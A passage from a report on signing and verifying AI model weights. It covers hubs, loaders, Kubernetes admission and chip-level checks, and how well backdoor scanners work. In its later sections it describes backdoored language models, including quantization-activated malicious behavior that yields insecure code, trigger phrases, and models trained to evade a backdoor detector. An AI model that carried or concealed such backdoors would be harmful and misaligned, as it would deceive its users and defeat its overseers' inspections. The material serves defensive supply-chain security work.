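| Bare private key | A genuine copy of the publisher's public key |
| Self-signed certificate | A genuine copy of that certificate |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority that issued it |
| Sigstore | Sigstore and the company that runs the signer's login |

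Sigstore is an open-source project that lets publishers sign without managing a long-lived key. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or uses the identity of an automated build system. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a signing key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.

Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. The log entry works like a trusted timestamp, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

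This method avoids the problem Samsung and other phone makers had when their permanent keys leaked. But an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign models in its name. A publisher that monitors the log would see the false signature.

### How a user checks the signature

The user gives the verification tool the model's folder, the signature file and the signer identity they expect. The tool checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to that identity. It then hashes the files on the user's computer and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

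If someone changes the weights in the three-file model from "hello" to "Hello", their hash begins 185f8db3 instead of 2cf24dba, and the check fails. Updating the manifest to match would invalidate the publisher's signature. The check also fails if a file is removed, as Red Hat showed when it signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted config.json.

An attacker could replace the signature with a valid one from their own account. The user is protected only if they have specified the right signer's identity, which they must get from a source the attacker doesn't control. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker could also substitute an older model signed by the same publisher, perhaps one with a known fault, unless the user checks the model's name and version.

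The signature protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that altered templates and other supporting files in deployments where the publisher had signed only some files, such as the weights. Signing and verifying the whole release would have prevented the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely sign every file.

A signed pickle file can still run malicious code. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, suggests that organizations might ban pickle files under a rule separate from signature checks. It also proposes signed statements about other properties, such as a model's score on a particular test. The user would then know who vouched for the score, but would still have to decide whether to believe them.

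### How long signing and checking take

Most of the work in signing or verifying a model is hashing, so the time depends on the model's size and the computer's speed. Sigstore published times for Falcon-7B, a 14 GB model, from a single run on each of two machines. A server with 48 virtual processors signed it in 2.1 seconds and verified it in 1.8 seconds. A machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory took about two minutes to sign it and about two minutes to verify it.

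Larger models take longer to hash. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that a 100 GB model can take several minutes on an ordinary processor. They propose hashing models on the graphics processors that run them.

Kliukovkin found a simpler way to avoid most of the delay, which is to hash the data while it downloads. In his test, downloading 140 GB took 37 minutes. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing afterwards added about 20 minutes because the computer had to read everything from the disk again. He did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model. Speed is therefore a weak reason not to check downloads, although checking again each time a model loads from disk would take longer.

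### Who signs models

The chipmaker NVIDIA runs a model hub called the NGC Catalog. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025 and calls NGC the first major hub to offer signed models. These models have a badge on the website, and users can download NVIDIA's certificate to check the signatures.

NVIDIA also signs other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy. It doesn't prove that the weights match what Meta released, so the user has to trust NVIDIA to have obtained and prepared them properly.

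IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reported the signed release in October 2025. IBM still describes model signing as experimental and warns that the tools may change in ways that break existing uses. Red Hat distributes a Granite model in a signed container image (a package of software and its supporting files), which users check with a different tool.

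Google experimented with signing on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signed each upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checked the signature and displayed the result. Kaggle does not appear to have since announced that it signs all uploads this way.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with GPG, an older signing tool, and says this guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. In June 2026, its *Changelog* announced that automated build systems on GitHub and GitLab could upload models by proving their identity, without storing a password-like token. This makes it harder for a thief to upload a fake version, but it doesn't give users a signature to check after downloading the model.

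### Whether loaders check the publisher's signature

Hugging Face's guide to loading models in Transformers covers safe formats, bundled code and fixed versions, but does not mention checking a publisher's signature. Kliukovkin, who contributes to the model-serving platform KServe, wrote in July 2026 that enforcing signatures on downloaded models "remains manual". No mainstream loader appears to have announced that it verifies publishers' signatures by default, though a particular loader may have added a check since July 2026.

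Even NVIDIA's software leaves signature checking to the user. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's package for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums, which are hashes used to detect changes. To check the signature, the user must identify the exact model version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a separate tool.

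Checking the publisher's signature matters if the hub supplies the checksums along with the model. An attacker who breaks into the hub could replace both, but could not forge the signature without the publisher's private key.

Organizations can already set up automatic checks of model signatures on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. An add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat also distributes, checks a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, but only if an administrator has labeled that program for checking.

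## Could a loader or a hub refuse unsigned models?

A rule that accepted any valid signature would stop few attackers, because anyone can sign a model with a key they generated themselves. A useful rule has to specify whose signatures count and what those signers must vouch for. The Coalition for Secure AI leaves that choice to whoever uses the model, and divides signed claims into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a signer to the hash of a model. A provenance claim adds how the signer made the model and from what. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score.

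Suppose a hospital accepts only models signed by two named companies or its own staff, and rejects any model trained on data it doesn't trust. Its software checks that the signer is on the list, then verifies the signature, then compares the signed claims with the hospital's policy. These checks don't prove that the claims are true, but if a signer turns out to have lied, the hospital can stop trusting that signer.

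*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model when a publisher uploads it, when someone chooses it for an application, and when a developer uses it to build another model. Four components could refuse a model at those moments: the hub, the loader, the system that admits software to a company's servers, and the operating system or chip beneath the loader.

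### The hub

Google (2023) proposed that hubs put a badge on signed models, which would guide users toward them and give publishers a reason to sign. The later Kaggle prototype signed uploads automatically, and OpenSSF explains that the hub confirmed to Sigstore which account was uploading. An access list determines which accounts may sign for an organization, so a stranger can't sign as Meta.

Users of this system have to trust both Sigstore and the hub's login system. Signing eliminates the risk that a hub could alter a model only if the publisher signs with an identity the hub doesn't control, although the Coalition for Secure AI says signing eliminates that risk completely. If the hub vouches for its own uploaders, an intruder who took over its login system could get a certificate in any publisher's name and sign an altered model. The publisher would notice only if it was watching Sigstore's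 public log.

The Kaggle prototype signed uploads but did not reject unsigned ones. The Coalition suggests that hubs could reject models with invalid or incomplete signatures, or with files that the signed manifest doesn't list. A hub could check again before each download to catch files altered in storage. Only the hub's operator could override a refusal, but the publisher could post the model on another site for users to download.

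An attacker could also open an account and sign a model with it. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers altered a model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name that resembled the original publisher's. Google argued that signatures would make such attacks detectable, because the altered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. With automatic signing, the fake would pass the check under the lookalike name. It could be traced to a person only if the hub knew who owned the account, which would require identity checks like those Google now requires of Android developers.

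### The loader

Google's 2023 plan also called for signing and verification in the functions that save and load models. In Sigstore's description, a developer publishing a model would call the usual save function, and the software would sign the model automatically. The load function could then check the signature before opening the files.

The loader's maintainers would have to choose the trust anchors. They could include Sigstore's root certificate, but the loader would also need a list of the expected signer for each model. The hub could supply this list, but anyone who broke into the hub could then change it. Or the loader could follow Android's rule for updates and accept new versions of a model only from whoever signed the first, but it would then be as vulnerable as Android to a counterfeit first download.

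Most loaders would probably let the user override a refusal with a setting, as they do for pickle files. A determined user could also install an older version, switch to another loader or, since many loaders are open source, delete the check. Malware already running under the user's account could do the same, because the loader has no more privilege than the malware.

An attacker who has only published a malicious file can't change the loader on a stranger's computer until the stranger opens the file. A check in the loader would work against this attacker if the loader finished the check before reading the model, because a pickle file can run code as it opens.

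Device makers can enforce the check more strictly than the maintainers of a Python library, who can't lock down their users' computers. *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices*, a guide from Thistle, which sells security software for embedded devices, recommends that an application verify its model every time it starts. In its documentation for a stricter Linux design, Thistle warns that an attacker with high privileges can bypass the signature check unless the manufacturer also locks down the rest of the system, including with Secure Boot and signed kernel modules.

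### The company cluster

Many companies run AI models on clusters of servers with Kubernetes, which starts programs in units called pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains how to set up the Sigstore add-on. An administrator specifies where the model and its signature are, the signer's exact identity, and the login service that confirmed that identity. When someone creates a pod with the right label, the add-on inserts a small program that runs first and verifies the model. If the check fails, the main program does not start.

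The administrator therefore chooses the trust anchor and can change the policy. But anyone with permission to create pods can avoid the check by leaving off the label. In their talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma (2026) combined the add-on with Kyverno to block programs that refer to unsigned models. Kyverno applies an organization's rules to what people submit to the cluster.

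Sigstore also has a more general tool for enforcing signature policies and plans to connect the model check to it. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, that tool by default checks only the parts of a cluster that have opted in. An administrator can have it check every part except those specifically excluded instead. Employees would then need the administrator's permission to run an unsigned model on the cluster, much as iPhone users need Apple's permission to run an app.

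The add-on would still miss a model that the main program downloads after starting, because it checks files on a disk attached to the pod before then. If the disk remains writable, someone could also replace the files after the check. The company can reduce both risks by restricting internet access and making the disk read-only, but it can't stop someone from running a copy of the model on a personal laptop. Sigstore described the add-on as alpha software, meaning an early version still under active development.

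### The operating system and the chip

Apple comes closest to checking models below the loader, in the kernel driver for the Neural Engine, the part of its chips designed to run AI models. ANE Guide's *Security and isolation*, an independent analysis, found that the driver makes three checks before the engine runs a compiled model program. It verifies the program's signature. It checks that the file on disk is on the system's list of trusted files and that nobody has swapped it for another. When an app tries to use a program already in memory, the driver also confirms that the app has the same code-signing identity as the one that loaded the program.

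The engine's firmware relies on the kernel to verify signatures and doesn't verify them itself, so an attacker who took control of the kernel might be able to bypass the checks.

These checks do not appear to let Apple veto the models developers use. In the 2026 conference talk *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework*, Webb said that Apple was opening its programming framework to nearly any language model, whether it ran on the device or on a server. An app can also run a model on the main processor without using the Neural Engine.

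Apple has kept tighter control over changes to its own built-in language model. *Foundation Models adapter training* describes how developers could specialize that model with an adapter, a package of about 160 MB of extra weights. Anyone in Apple's developer program could train and test an adapter, but they needed an entitlement from Apple to put it in a released app. Each adapter also worked with only one version of the built-in model. In June 2026, Apple confirmed in a forum thread called *Adapter Training Toolkit* that it had stopped supporting adapters as of the version 27 operating systems. Developers who relied on adapters could not override that decision.

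Apple also applies signature checks to AI software on servers. When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, it can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, an Apple service that processes requests without keeping the user's data. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company's devices trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved. In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, which use NVIDIA chips. Google owns those machines but can't approve different software for them. The rule covers only Apple's service, so Google can run other models on its other servers.

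Many accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, don't check who supplied the weights. *WADJET* (2026) describes a typical design for small devices. The main processor gives the accelerator the locations of the inputs and weights, then sends a start signal, and the accelerator processes whatever is there. A single run of a language model took 210 of these jobs in the paper's system. *WADJET* proposes hardware that would authorize each job as a whole, so that compromised software could not change part of it.

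Even if the loader checks the weights, someone with access to the memory could alter them before the chip uses them. *SILK* (2026) proposes an accelerator that authenticates data as it arrives and withholds results until the check is complete. This added 0.41% to the time taken to read all the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking weights in hardware.

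Other proposals restrict where a model can run. *Tessera* (2026) encrypts each model with its own key, and a secure part of the chip checks the identity of any app that tries to use the model. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to one device. Both would help a developer prevent copying, but a device that enforced these restrictions on one model could still run unsigned models from other sources.

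*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closer to an iPhone-style rule for models. It proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that enforces rules on their use. The rules could require a current license for certain computations, or allow a model to run only with particular safeguards. The chip's owner or a group of governments might set the rules.

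*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these devices as conceptual. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips with few or no such controls would keep working for years, so people could use them to avoid the rules. No company appears to sell a general-purpose AI chip that runs only weights signed by approved publishers.

### When a user changes a signed model

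People often modify models after downloading them, which invalidates the publisher's signature. For example, a clinic might download a signed model, fine-tune it (train it further) on its own medical notes, and then quantize it (store each weight less precisely) so that it fits on a laptop.

After the fine-tuning, four of the weights are 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.91. A simple 4-bit method divides them all by 0.13, which turns the largest into 7, and rounds the results to whole numbers:

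| Weight after fine-tuning | Stored number | Weight the loader recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.13 |
| −0.50 | −4 | −0.52 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.39 |
| 0.91 | 7 | 0.91 |

The recovered weights are close to the fine-tuned ones, so the model may behave much as it did before quantization. But the file's bytes have changed, so its hash no longer matches the publisher's manifest. A loader that accepted only the publisher's signature would refuse the clinic's model.

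The publisher has never seen the new model and has no reason to sign it, so the clinic has to. It signs a manifest of the new files, along with a provenance claim that gives the hash of the original and describes the fine-tuning and quantization. Another hospital's loader can then verify the clinic's signature, find the original's hash in the claim, and verify the publisher's signature on the original. The Coalition calls this signature chaining and ranks it second of three levels of adoption, after signing individual models and before automated policies based on detailed records.

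The chain records the clinic's claim that it started from the publisher's model. A dishonest signer could name a respected model as the source of an unrelated one, and every signature would still be valid. If the quantization tool always produces the same output from the same input, someone with the fine-tuned weights could repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Repeating the fine-tuning is much harder and would require confidential medical notes.

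Ayushi and Sharma list quantized models, and models with adapters merged into their weights, among the cases where verification still fails. Keeping the adapter separate would leave the original files unchanged, so the clinic would need to sign only its adapter. Publishers could also sign their own quantized versions, so users wouldn't have to make them.

Even an accurate chain can lead to a harmful model. In the 4-bit example, any weight between 0.325 and 0.455 becomes 0.39, provided the largest weight stays the same. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed how an attacker can exploit this rounding. The attacker makes a malicious model, then retrains it to behave well at full precision while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value. The published model passes tests, but the malicious behavior returns when a user quantizes it.

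*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to the more complicated quantization methods used with GGUF, the file format of the popular loaders Ollama and llama.cpp. The paper demonstrated it on three language models and nine types of quantization. In one test, the attack made a model write insecure code after quantization, with a reported difference of 88.7% from the full-precision version. Research cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) found that fine-tuning can itself activate hidden behavior. Inspecting the original model therefore can't establish that a derivative is safe, even if everyone involved signed honestly and described their changes correctly.

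### What an inspection of weights could find

Apple's notarization scan compares software with known malware, but a model's weights are only numbers, and Google (2025) called them "uninspectable". Researchers have since found some ways to inspect weights for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In one test model, starting a question with "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

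The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded a multi-year program on detecting backdoors in AI models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main methods in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. This is fast but much less effective on large models. The other searches for an input that triggers the bad behavior. This worked better but needed much more computing power. According to the report, detecting backdoors in large language models is still an unsolved challenge. The researchers also found that ordinary training can create accidental triggers, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone sabotaged the model.

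In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* introduced a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples used to create the backdoor. The scanner extracts some of the memorized text and looks for recurring phrases. It then tests whether each phrase dominates the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is too few to show that a scanner would be safe to use on a hub. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of 13, but on a hub with a million clean models it would wrongly flag about 100,000.

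Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's central assumption on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

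Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested another scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. The scanner labeled four of those five as backdoored, and labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A hub that admitted only models the scanner cleared would have rejected all 22, though an investigator might still find the labels useful. The change an inspector needs to find may also be very small. Tanveer made Microsoft's Phi-2 produce a chosen word in response to a trigger by altering about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion parameters (0.0002%), which took 332 seconds.

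*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for backdoor triggers in the weights alone, since running a suspect model to test it may be risky. The method compares the suspect fine-tuned model with the original and with several clean fine-tuned versions. It then ranks every token (a word or piece of a word) by how unusually the suspect model's weights have changed in relation to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

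Khilar then tried to defeat the method. In the most effective attack, Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the detector's score low. The detector failed to identify the trigger in any of the eight models, although the backdoors still worked every time. If a hub published its scanner, attackers could use the same approach. Keeping the scanner secret would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for honest publishers to challenge a false alarm.

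Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can build certain neural networks with backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect. According to Khilar, these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Other theoretical work suggests that backdoors added by fine-tuning on malicious examples should be easier to recover. Scanning may therefore catch many ordinary attacks but never be able to certify that a model has no backdoor. A scanner's operator could still sign a narrower statement that a given version found no trigger in a given set of files.

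### Whether refusal should be the default

The strongest reason to enforce signatures by default is that most users will never run a separate verification tool. A loader that checked automatically could protect them from an altered model or an impostor's update. Many ways around the check require the user's cooperation, so they matter less when the user wants protection. Companies have an even stronger reason to enforce signatures, because they already control their servers and can draw up a list of approved models. Phone makers can do the same for the models they supply with their operating systems.

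The rule would be much harder to apply to public hubs, where publishers rarely sign their models. A loader that suddenly refused every unsigned model would block so much harmless work that many users would turn the check off. Volunteers who publish quantized versions would have to sign them, and users would have to decide which of those volunteers to trust. The check also wouldn't stop anyone intent on misusing a model, who could copy the files and open them with a loader that ignored signatures.

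Mandatory signing would also give hubs more power over publication. A hub that accepted only verified publishers could exclude someone by closing their account, as Microsoft did to the developer of VeraCrypt. The publisher could move to another hub, but that wouldn't help if popular loaders accepted only signatures approved by the first one. Hugging Face has both a hub and a loader, so it could impose both restrictions. Letting users add their own trust anchors to the loader would limit that power.

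A loader could start by refusing only models whose signature is invalid or comes from an unexpected signer, and just warn about models that were never signed. It would have to keep a record of which publishers normally sign their models, because otherwise an attacker could delete the signature file and get a warning instead of a refusal. Android's signature schemes use signed markers to prevent a similar attack.
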